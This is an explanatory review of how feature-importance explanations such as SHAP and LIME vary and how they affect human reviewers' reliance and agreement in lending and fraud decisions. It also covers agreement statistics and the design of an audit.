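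Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that more confidence without more accuracy points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The worry is reasonable, but showing automation bias would require evidence that people followed wrong recommendations more often. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, so the results may not apply to people who do this work every day. The researchers also didn't report whether analysts who saw different formulations of the same case made the same decision.

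To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values. On average, the networks' top feature matched the top feature from a much fuller calculation only 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one. These two versions raised confidence most, so some of that confidence probably came from charts that ranked the wrong feature first.

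Developers often choose between explanations using automatic quality metrics, to avoid testing them on people. One common metric removes features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Another adds them back and measures how quickly it becomes confident again. Sparsity measures how much an explanation concentrates on a few features. The zero baseline did best when features were removed, and the filtered conditional version did best when they were added back and was also the sparsest. People found these two the most confusing of the eight. Across individual cases, none of the standard metrics was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence.

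### SHAP or LIME

LIME and SHAP gave the two features slightly different contributions for the loan but ranked them the same. With more features, the rankings may differ too.

In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) used SHAP and LIME to explain a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, trained on a 23-feature version of the German Credit data. Three ways of calculating SHAP gave the same top ten features, but only six of these were in LIME's top ten. Two lists of ten picked at random from the 23 features would share about four. The SHAP versions all apply the same rule, so their agreement doesn't prove they're right. On artificial data where the researchers had set each feature's true importance, no method matched it consistently.

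More sampling doesn't remove this disagreement. Krishna and colleagues explained a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants. The data had only seven features, so they could try every group of features for SHAP, and they increased LIME's samples until its explanations stopped changing much. They also used four methods based on how the prediction responds to small changes in the inputs. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. But LIME and SHAP ranked the parts of an image almost identically.

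Practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of them, about a third of the reasons people gave for their choices concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition. Choosing an explanation because it fits what one already believes defeats much of the purpose of having an explanation. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts at work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, and five had no method.

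### Retraining the model

Retraining, unlike the causes described so far, changes the model itself. A bank may retrain its model when new repayment records arrive. Even two training runs on the same data can produce models that are equally accurate overall but use the features differently. If people with high utilisation also tend to miss payments, one model might rely on utilisation and the other on missed payments. Both models could give this applicant 38% but produce different charts, each correct for its own model.

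Hwang and colleagues found that, on the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed explanations more than rerunning the explainer did, while on the two large ones it generally changed them less. This makes sense because a model trained on a few hundred people depends more on random variation in training. Retraining can also change the prediction, so some of the disagreement between explanations may come from different scores.

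### What the remedies leave unsolved

The simplest remedy is to fix the explainer's seed, so that Asha and Ben see the same chart. The chart is then repeatable, but the choice of reasons is still arbitrary. Alice would always hear about her credit amount with one seed and her savings with another. A bank could try several seeds and keep the one whose reasons looked best. The bank should also check that the seed setting works. In the German Credit tests, which had too many features for the program to try every group, the setting didn't control which groups it sampled.

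A stable summary of the baseline data can similarly produce explanations that differ from those computed with the full data. K-means sampling, which groups similar people and uses a representative of each group, made reruns much more alike. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit data, its top three features differed from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with only 6% for ordinary random samples.

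Larger samples reduce disagreement more. With 1,600 comparison people instead of 100, the share of pairs with different top three features in Give Me Some Credit fell from 49% to 19%. Explaining 9,000 cases with the smaller sample took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or nearly 10 seconds each. If time grew in proportion to the sample, the larger one would take over two and a half minutes per case, which may be too slow for a busy bank. Using all the training data removed the disagreement on the diabetes dataset, which has few enough features for the program to try every group of them. For neural networks on German Credit, about 9–13% of pairs still differed with most sampling methods.

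LIME involves the same trade-off. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, found that its running time grew in proportion to the number of altered copies, and that three runs with 100 copies gave noticeably different explanations of one image. They proposed combining each new estimate with prior knowledge. For a single feature, the formula is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\hat{\beta}$$

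Here μ₀ is the prior estimate, β̂ is the estimate from *n* new copies, λ is the strength of the prior, and α and *w* adjust for the precision and weight of the copies. A stronger prior makes the explanation more stable because less of it depends on the random copies. If the prior is poor, the explanation will be poor even though it is stable.

Exact methods such as TreeSHAP can remove the sampling noise. Hwang and colleagues didn't use TreeSHAP even for their tree models, so their figures may overstate the problem for a bank that does. But an exact method still needs a baseline and a rule for missing features, and its results will still differ from LIME's. The bank has to make those choices, ideally for reasons it can defend, and keep a record of the chart the reviewer saw.

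A more drastic approach is to change the model so that explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control during training. Reviewers might then see fewer conflicting charts, but the methods could agree and still be wrong, and the bank would have to check whether the new model predicts as well as the old one.

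The remaining option is to show the uncertainty. Hwang and colleagues suggest running the explanation several times and reporting each feature's range of contributions and how often it reached the top three. For Alice, no feature reached the top three in more than three of the five runs. A reviewer who saw this would know not to rely heavily on any one list. However, five runs take five times as long, and they don't show the effect of a different baseline or method. How to present such results to people without technical training is still an open question. The lender may also have to give Alice specific reasons for turning her down, and repeated runs don't settle which reasons to give.

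## How explanations change an individual reviewer's decision

Suppose the bank uses only one explanation method, so every reviewer of the loan file sees the same two bars. Asha's refusal still wouldn't show whether the bars influenced her, since she might have refused because of the score alone.

Researchers can separate the effect of a feature-importance chart from the effect of the score in two ways. They can record a reviewer's decision based on the score alone, then add the chart and see whether the decision changes. They can also compare reviewers who see both with similar reviewers who see only the score.

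### From reading to deciding

Ben might start by reading the loan application and forming a view, perhaps only a hunch. He would then check which features have long bars in the chart and compare them with the ones he would have picked. If the model seems to have relied on the wrong features, he would trust its score less. Finally, he would follow the model's recommendation or override it. People skip steps, and a reviewer with a strong first view may barely glance at the chart.

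Reliance is how closely a reviewer's decisions follow the model's recommendations. Following a wrong recommendation is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. For a loan, though, it isn't obvious what "wrong" means. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applications with identical features. The model recommends approving both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, a reviewer who approved both relied on the model appropriately for the first loan and overrelied on it for the second, though nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the reviewer followed the model in the kinds of cases where one would expect it to do better than the reviewer.

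That standard is fairer to the reviewer but harder to apply, because it requires knowing how well the model and the reviewer each do on cases of that kind. Experiments usually count right and wrong outcomes instead. This works reasonably well for comparing groups over hundreds of cases, since luck should affect both groups about equally, but it's a poor way to judge Ben on a single loan.

### What people say while they decide

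In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud to see how they get from an explanation to a decision. Most participants worked in technology or research, and 42% called themselves experts in machine learning. Half judged from census profiles whether people earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed people's professions from online biographies.

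Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then again with the model's predictions. Eight of the predictions came with a LIME explanation (a bar chart for incomes, highlighted words for biographies). The other eight came with the two most similar people in the training data, along with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The researchers picked cases so that the model was right only 62.5% of the time, which gave participants plenty of errors to catch.

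Participants who overrode the model drew on three kinds of intuition. Some had a strong hunch about the answer. One, who knew a bit about truck drivers' pay, said "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction". Others used what they knew about the features, such as by inferring a person's career stage from their age, education and job, then objecting that the model had given age too little weight. Still others had general beliefs about where models go wrong, and distrusted predictions that relied on gender or had conflicting evidence.

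People with only a weak hunch studied the explanation most closely, although they had the least knowledge to check it against. If they found nothing wrong with it, they tended to go along with the model.

The think-aloud sessions also show how two people can interpret the same explanation in opposite ways. For one biography, the model predicted "professor" and the highlighted words were medical. A reader could take this as a sign that the model had mistaken a doctor for an academic, but the participant decided that the person could be a professor of medicine and accepted the prediction.

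Even people who agree on what is wrong with an explanation can decide differently. Some participants rejected correct predictions because they disagreed with a detail, such as the exact weight of a feature. Others found the highlighted words meaningless and followed the model anyway. A feature-importance chart doesn't show how much a bad reason should count against the conclusion, so each reader has to decide. If Asha and Ben both think 6 points is too much for a short credit history, Asha may mentally lower the score a little while Ben disregards it.

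The paper's counts show what happened to people's first answers when they saw the LIME explanations. This table combines the two tasks.

| Model's prediction | Person's first answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 95 | 89 |
| Right | Wrong | 35 | 25 |
| Wrong | Right | 31 | 13 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 47 | 3 |

Participants corrected 28 wrong answers and abandoned 24 right ones. Their accuracy rose from 60.6% when working alone to 62.5%, which was also the model's accuracy on these cases.

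Most of the harm came from the third row, where participants had the right answer, saw a wrong prediction, and switched to it in 18 of 31 cases. Eight of these switches were in the income task. In five of them, the participant admitted having little idea and deferred to the model. In the other three, the participant looked at only some of the features and agreed with them. In four of the ten switches in the biography task, participants disagreed with the explanation but still followed the prediction.

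Participants did better when they were shown similar people, getting about 71% right on both tasks. When the model had been wrong about both of the similar people, participants took this as a sign that it might be wrong again. In LIME explanations, the evidence for and against the prediction was close to balanced more often when the model was wrong (41 of 78 decisions, by the paper's counts) than when it was right (23 of 130), but hardly any participants mentioned this subtler warning.

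Chen and colleagues did not include a group that saw predictions without explanations, so the predictions alone might have caused all 18 of those surrenders. The study is therefore better evidence about how people reason with explanations than about how much explanations change their decisions. It also suggests that reviewers are poor judges of which kind of explanation helps them. Eleven participants preferred the feature-based explanations, but seven of them did better with the explanations that showed similar people.

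### Three fraud analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of explanations separately from the effect of the model's score. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer, using the fraud-detection system they already knew. The researchers selected payments for which the model's prediction was uncertain. Half of these were fraudulent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

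The analysts first worked from the payment data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation added as well. Each explanation listed the six features, out of 111, that contributed most to the model's score. It came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for explaining models made of decision trees.

| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments flagged | Average time |
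|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The analysts worked 15 seconds faster per payment with the score, and their decisions were about as accurate as a coin flip. One possible reason is that the model had low confidence on all of these payments, so its scores were of little use but may still have distracted the analysts from the data.

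The relevant comparison for the chart is with the score alone. Every explanation came with higher accuracy than that, by between 5 and 9 points. People who had the data, the score and an explanation still did worse than people with the data alone, but the score accounts for that difference.

The gains over the score alone could all be chance. Even the drop from 62% to 51% was significant only by the study's lenient standard (p = 0.08). The analysts also saw the explanations last, after practicing with the score on 200 payments, so they might have improved without any explanation. The model gave them a score but no proposed decision, so there were no overrides to count.

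The three methods often picked different features for the same payment. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their six features, SHAP and LIME 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter only 23.5%. One feature appeared in 90% of LIME's explanations, and the analysts thought LIME sped them up the least. Yet accuracy didn't differ reliably between the methods, so an analyst could apparently read quite different reasons for a score and be right about as often. The analyst might still have decided differently on a particular payment.

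### Students checking alerts

Some reviewers see only the cases a model has flagged and have to pick out the false alarms. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP helps with this. Participants always saw the model's confidence score, so only the SHAP chart varied.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates on a machine learning course reviewed people whom a five-feature model had flagged as earning more than $50,000. For each of ten cases, students made a judgment from the features and the score, then immediately judged the case again with a SHAP chart added. They were right 59% of the time without the chart and 61% with it, and a further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than 5 percentage points. This is a fairly strong null result because the students barely improved even with both the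 chart and a second look at each case. In a separate set of cases, they reported about the same mental effort with and without the chart.

The second experiment used 13 features and 57 participants, mostly graduate students, who judged alerts about school pupils' maths results. For each case, one group saw a chart and the other didn't. Again the charts had no clear effect on accuracy, but this time the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit or harm. The researchers also timed the decisions but couldn't draw a conclusion because the data didn't suit their statistical model. They reported how often participants judged alerts correctly, but not how often participants rejected them (the override rate).

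The charts did change the reasons people gave. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants without the chart mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 whose chart showed a long bar for it. The researchers found similar shifts in 5 of the 14 cases they examined. This matters to a lender even if its decisions stay the same, because applicants may hear those reasons.

In the first experiment, groups of students also wrote about how they had decided. They relied most on the features, then on the confidence score. If the SHAP chart looked sensible, they took it as evidence that the prediction was right, and if it looked odd, they adjusted the score in their heads. Adjusting the score is the better use of the chart. For example, one group noticed that a capital gain had lowered a person's score, thought this was backwards, and treated the score as too low.

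### Call workers and faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. The score came with no explanation, so the workers' decisions are not evidence of how feature-importance charts affect reviewers.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a software fault. For a time, the system fed the model zeros in place of some families' records, so workers saw some scores that were too low or too high. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and examined the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports, some from before the tool arrived and some from after.

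Workers responded to the tool but sometimes overrode it. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but for the reports with the highest recalculated risk, the share rose from 58% to 71%. When the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. Workers still declined 34% of these investigations, and 43% of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault.

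Workers also caught scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the families they investigated in that range, more than half of those whose score was too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers seem to have picked out families who needed help.

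The reviewers may not have known that a score was wrong, but they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct figures. Someone who has just taken an alarming call will probably investigate whatever score the screen shows. The data can't give an accuracy rate like the one for fraud, because nobody knows what an investigation would have found in homes that nobody visited. The study also doesn't report how long decisions took.

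De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have helped or hurt. If the screen had listed the inputs, a worker might have noticed "no previous reports" listed for a family with a thick file. Or the list might have looked complete enough that the worker never opened the file. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, and people who start with the score on the screen may depend on it more. Chen and colleagues cite research by Cheng and Chouldechova, who found that less experienced child-welfare workers followed risk scores more closely, while senior workers checked more for themselves.

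### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Many experiments have found that explanations leave overreliance unchanged or make it worse. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh up whether checking is worth the effort, rather than following a machine out of laziness or bias whatever comes with its advice. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the answer much less work.

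In one study, a simulated AI told participants which of four exits a maze led to, and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

For small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares), the highlighted route made no reliable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. For 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers had predicted an effect for medium mazes too, so that result did not fit their theory as well. In a second experiment, other participants got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right…"). The list contained the same information but was tedious to follow across a large maze, and it worked no better than the answer alone.

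In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent.

Fok and Weld claim more narrowly that explanations let a person and a model together outperform either one alone only to the extent that they help the person verify the answer. They examined 29 results from earlier studies and judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, including the maze experiments. In all five, the team outperformed both the person and the model. It also did so in three of the other 24, but in those three, teams in which the person saw only the model's answers and confidence did too.

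This pattern is striking but somewhat weaker than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. Their test is also demanding, since it requires the reviewer and model together to outperform the model alone. A bank would want to know whether an explanation helps reviewers make better decisions than they would with the score alone, and an explanation could do that even if the team still performs worse than the model.

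The two accounts differ over loans, though not over mazes. If effort is the main obstacle, paying Ben more for good decisions should make him check the model's reasons more carefully and catch more of its mistakes. But he can already check everything in the chart within a minute, and he can't tell from it whether the applicant will repay, because that hasn't happened yet. A bonus might get him to phone the applicant, but he still couldn't verify the model's prediction from the chart the way he could verify a route through a maze.

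The fraud study fits this reading. Fraud is hard to spot, and Vasconcelos and colleagues expect explanations to help most on hard tasks, as long as they make checking easier. A list of six contributions doesn't make checking easier, because the analyst still has to work out whether the payment is fraudulent. The first experiment by Weerts and colleagues resembles the small mazes, because participants had only five features to read and a chart of them saved no work.

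The result from showing participants similar people, in the study by Chen and colleagues, is harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's argument. Knowing what two similar people earn doesn't verify what this person earns, yet participants given this help did better than both the model and their own unaided answers. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes expose an error so glaring that the reviewer knows to ignore the model, and a model that gets both of the nearest matches wrong comes close to that. No group saw the predictions without an explanation, so the predictions alone may also have been enough to improve their answers.

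Senoner and colleagues (2024) found gains with visual explanations. This may not contradict the sceptics, because a mark on a picture may point to something a reviewer can recognise, which makes it more like the highlighted route than a bar for credit utilisation. A visual format isn't enough by itself, though. Fok and Weld's collection includes two image-classification studies in which people saw maps of the important regions, yet person and model together did not outperform both the person alone and the model alone.

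Feature-importance charts can show that a model relied on a bad reason, but Fok and Weld argue that this seldom improves decisions. Models often make mistakes for plausible reasons, so the chart looks fine. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and a reviewer who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. Even a reviewer who understands that a bad reason doesn't make the answer wrong still has to work out the case independently.

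A chart may be more useful as a guide to what to check elsewhere, as it was when Carol asked for six months of card statements. The call workers in Allegheny County had no chart and still did not follow many wrong scores, because they had other information to compare them with. If a bank gives its reviewers a chart but no time to ask for statements, it drops the step that catches mistakes.

### Reasons written as arguments

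An explanation can also be a written argument for the model's answer, which a language model can produce for almost any decision. Unlike a feature-importance chart, a written argument can give reasons to accept the answer, and it need not show how much each feature contributed. Findings about one type of explanation therefore may not apply to the other.

Fok and Weld collected mixed results for written reasons. A person and a model working together failed to do better than both the person alone and the model alone when predicting stock prices and, in one study, when answering questions about long documents. Together they did better than both on trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles, and two sets of multiple-choice questions where people could interact with the explanation.

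Fok and Weld illustrate the difference with two highlighted texts. In the first, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. In the second, the question is whether a film review is positive, and highlighted praise for the special effects can't confirm that because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible. A written case for refusing the loan would have the same problem as the highlighted praise if it only restated the applicant's features in confident prose. It would be more useful if it pointed Ben to a document he could open, such as a bank statement showing a returned payment.

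### Making reviewers think first

Cognitive forcing designs make people think about a case before they can rely on advice, for example by making them wait for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several such designs. People followed wrong advice less often, but also followed right advice less often. They did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

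More thought may not be enough when the explanation contains little useful information. Chen and colleagues point out that their participants were thinking aloud, which should have kept them engaged, and that LIME explanations still didn't reduce their overreliance. Having Asha study two bars for thirty seconds won't tell her anything new about the applicant, but spending that time on the foreign bank's letter might.

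Another option is to have the model present evidence for and against each possible decision without recommending any of them. Fok and Weld suggest that this could stop people from fixating on the first answer they see, though it takes more effort. The reviewer would also have no recommendation to override.

A bank could also ask reviewers to record a decision before they see the model's output. Committing to an answer may make them less likely to follow the model, whether it is right or wrong, but once the bank knows who repaid, it could build a table like the one above from its own cases. To separate the chart's effect from the score's, the bank would have to reveal them one at a time and ask for a decision after each. Some reviewers would also need to get a second look at the score without the chart, because people sometimes change their minds just from looking again. Three decisions per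 file is too many for daily work but manageable for a sample.

Many institutions instead make it harder to disagree with the model than to agree with it. In Allegheny County, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline a mandatory investigation but not to go ahead with one. There may be good reasons for that when a child could be in danger. But if people weigh effort as Vasconcelos and colleagues think, such a rule will make them follow the model more often, whether it's right or wrong. A bank that asks for a written justification only when reviewers override the model has the same problem, and could ask for one when they agree too.

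## Measuring agreement between reviewers

To find out whether its reviewers make consistent decisions, a bank has to give the same files to more than one of them. Raw agreement is the share of files on which two reviewers make the same decision. Suppose Asha and Ben independently review the same 100 applications for new loans and the same 100 renewals.

| | New loans | Renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 60 | 85 |
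| Both refuse | 20 | 5 |
| Only Asha approves | 10 | 5 |
| Only Ben approves | 10 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 58% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.44 |

They agree more often on renewals, yet kappa is lower for renewals. Cohen's kappa measures how much two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept their usual approval rate but ignored the files. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Asha and Ben each approve 90% of renewals, so by chance they would both approve 81% and both refuse 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and they achieve 8 of the remaining 18 percentage points. For new loans, where each approves 70%, chance agreement is 58%, and they achieve 22 of the remaining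 42 points.

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, use the renewal counts as one of their test cases and treat low kappa alongside high agreement as a paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this paradox starts to appear once more than about 60% of cases fall in one category. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which squares the numbers of joint approvals and joint refusals, adds them, and divides the sum by the largest value that the reviewers' approval rates allow when those rates are equal. B is 0.88 for renewals and 0.69 for new loans, so it ranks renewals higher, whereas kappa ranks new loans higher.

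Kappa does reflect a real difference here, though. Ben refuses only 5 of the 10 renewals that Asha refuses, but 20 of the 30 new loans she refuses. A renewal customer whom one reviewer refuses would have had an even chance of approval from the other. The 90% agreement comes mostly from easy approvals. A bank can avoid arguing about the best statistic by publishing all four counts, along with separate agreement rates for approvals and refusals. It should be especially careful when comparing kappas with and without an explanation, because a chart that only made everyone stricter could change kappa by changing the approval rate.

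### More reviewers, more answers

Cohen's kappa compares two people, and Fleiss' kappa handles three or more. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) sets out Fleiss' kappa and extends it. For each file, the method calculates the share of reviewer pairs who agree. When Asha refuses, Ben approves and Carol asks for card statements, none of the three pairs agrees. If Carol had refused, one of the three pairs would agree. *P*ₒ is the average of this share over all files, and *P*ₑ is the sum of the squares of each decision's share of all votes. The formula uses only the number of votes for each decision, so different files can have different reviewers as long as every file has the same number of reviewers. But it treats "approve" against "ask for statements" as just as serious a disagreement as "approve" against "refuse".

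Reviewers also record reasons, often more than one per file. Moons and Vandervieren's extension can handle multiple answers, which neither kappa can. It calculates observed and chance agreement separately for each possible reason, adds up the amounts by which observed agreement exceeds chance, and divides by the largest total possible. It can also give some reasons more weight than others. A bank could use it to check whether two reviewers who both refuse an applicant would give that person the same reasons.

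For amounts, such as a credit limit or an estimate of risk, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. It asks how much of the variation in the figures comes from real differences between files. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* gives a common version of the model behind it:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + s_i + r_j + e_{ij}$$

The figure that reviewer *j* gives file *i* is the sum of an overall mean μ, an amount for the file, an amount for the reviewer's general generosity, and a remainder. If the last three have standard deviations of £3,000, £1,000 and £1,000, their variances, in millions, are 9, 1 and 1. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is the file's share of the total variance, which is 9/11, or 0.82.

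Another form, for consistency, ignores differences in how generous the reviewers are overall and gives 9/10. If Asha always set limits £1,000 below Ben's, the consistency form would still be a perfect 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both forms, because a gap between them reveals this kind of systematic difference. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten forms of the statistic, so an intraclass correlation is hard to interpret unless the report names the form used.

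Like kappa, the intraclass correlation depends on the mix of files. If the applicants were more alike, with a standard deviation of £1,000 between files, the same reviewers would score 0.33 for absolute agreement. Two of them would still differ by about £1,600 on average, assuming bell-shaped variation. That figure probably means more to a manager than the correlation does.

### Severity, habits and bad days

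Agreement statistics measure how much reviewers differ, but not in what ways. The usual way to divide up the differences comes from Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise*, a summary of their 2021 book with Daniel Kahneman. They define "noise" as unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. In a criminal sentencing study they cite, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years, which they say could be considered a breach of equal treatment under the law.

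Level noise is variation in average severity, as when one judge is tougher than another. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular kinds of case, so a generally tough judge may be lenient towards some offences. Occasion noise is variation within one person, who may be tired on Monday and patient on Tuesday. Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise is often the largest of the three.

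Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the book's formula, which counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise:

$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

Suppose Asha and Ben estimate the default risk of two applicants.

| | Foreign repayment record | Self-employed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 44% | 32% | 38% |
| Ben | 24% | 36% | 30% |
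| Average | 34% | 34% | 34% |

Asha's average is 4 points above the overall average and Ben's is 4 below, so level noise is 4 points. If severity were the only difference between them, Asha would have said 38% for both applicants and Ben 30%. Each actual estimate is 6 points away from those figures, so pattern noise is 6 points. System noise is the square root of 4² + 6², or about 7.2 points.

These four numbers can't show whether Asha always distrusts foreign records or read that file at the end of a long day. To separate a lasting habit from occasion noise, the bank would have to give her the same file again later.

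A feature-importance chart probably wouldn't reduce level noise much. If Asha is stricter because she thinks the bank should accept less risk, a breakdown of one applicant's score gives her no reason to change her mind. The chart could reduce or increase pattern noise. A long bar for utilisation might get everyone to look at the card balance, or it might alarm Asha and leave Ben unmoved. The chart could also reduce occasion noise by reminding a tired reviewer to check something, but one that changes from one run to the next could add to it.

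### How advice can drive reviewers apart

When everyone sees the same recommendation, one might expect their estimates to converge. Whether they do depends on how evenly they follow it. Suppose reviewer *i* starts with an estimate *x*ᵢ and moves a fraction *w*ᵢ of the way towards the model's advice *a*. Someone who ignores the advice has *w* = 0, and someone who adopts it completely has *w* = 1. The final estimate is

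$$y_i = a + (1 - w_i)(x_i - a)$$

Let the initial estimates have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and suppose that how far people move has nothing to do with where they started. The average squared distance of the final estimates from the advice is then E[(1 − *w*)²] × (*s*² + (*m* − *a*)²). Subtracting the square of their average distance, which is (1 − E[*w*])² × (*m* − *a*)², leaves the variance:

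$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = E[(1-w)^2]\,s^2 + \mathrm{Var}(w)\,(m-a)^2$$

The part containing *s*² is what remains of the original disagreement, and it shrinks as reviewers follow the advice. The part containing Var(*w*) is new disagreement, which appears when some reviewers follow the advice more than others. It grows with the square of the distance between the advice and the reviewers' average original opinion.

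In an invented example, four reviewers assess the original loan file, which the model scored at 38%. Their first estimates average 18%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the average is 20 points below the model's score.

| First estimate | If everyone moves halfway | If two ignore the score and two adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 23% | 8% |
| 8% | 23% | 38% |
| 28% | 33% | 28% |
| 28% | 33% | 38% |
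| **Standard deviation: 10** | **5** | **12.2** |

In both scenarios, average reliance is one half and the average final estimate is 28%. But the reviewers' estimates end up closer together than they began if all four move halfway to the score, and further apart if two adopt it and two ignore it. With the bank's cut-off at 35%, all four would have approved the loan before seeing the score, and all four still would after moving halfway. If two adopt the score, the vote is split two to two.

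An explanation could increase or reduce disagreement between reviewers without changing their average reliance on the model's score, and a study that reported only the average would find no effect. Disagreement would increase if the explanation convinced half the reviewers that the model is sound and the other half that it is unsound. It would fall by the same amount if reviewers who had been split between ignoring and adopting the score all came to rely on it partly.

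The risk of increasing disagreement is greatest when the model's advice is far from the reviewers' initial judgments. With the half-and-half split and the same initial standard deviation of 10, reviewers end up further apart than they began only if their initial average is more than about 14 points from the advice. If their average equals the advice, the split reduces the standard deviation to about 7.

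In practice, how far people move probably depends on where they start, since people with a strong hunch sometimes ignore the model. The formula would need more terms to account for this. It shows what could happen, but experiments such as *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) are needed to measure whether advice actually makes decisions more alike.

### An audit with duplicate files

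A bank could test its own explanations by sending each of 800 files to two reviewers, without telling them which of their files were duplicates or who had the other copy. For 400 files, both reviewers would see only the model's score and proposed decision. For the other 400, they would also see the chart. The bank would then compare how often the pairs disagreed with and without the chart.

The two reviewers of a file need the same documents and, in the chart group, the same chart. They should each record a decision before phoning anyone, since a reviewer who has spoken to the applicant is no longer judging the same case. The bank also has to settle in advance which decision the applicant will get if the reviewers disagree.

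Suppose pairs disagree on 20% of files when they see only the score. With 400 pairs in each group, the smallest difference the audit would detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{400}} \approx 0.08$$

or 8 percentage points. The audit would probably notice if the chart cut disagreement from 20% to 12%, but could easily miss a cut to 16%. Detecting a 4-point difference would take about four times as many pairs. A bank that found no significant difference with 400 pairs could not conclude that the chart had no effect on agreement.

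Even 8 points is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that every pair of decisions is independent. That would require 1,600 reviewers, more than a bank has. Suppose instead that each pair of colleagues within a group were paired for 20 files, and their results on different files had a correlation of only 0.05. The 400 pairs of decisions would then provide as much information as about 205 independent pairs, and the detectable difference would rise to 11 points. Rotating the pairs helps, but each reviewer's habits would still affect many results.

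Giving every reviewer some files with charts and some without may not solve this problem, because reviewers can apply what they learn from the charts to the other files. If the charts have taught Carol to check utilisation first, she may do so even when there is no chart, and comparing the two kinds of file will no longer isolate the charts' effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a related problem, in which a judge responds more to an algorithm's recommendations when a larger share of cases come with one. If reviewers respond to charts in a similar way, an audit that puts charts on half the files could find a different effect from the one charts would have if they were on every file.

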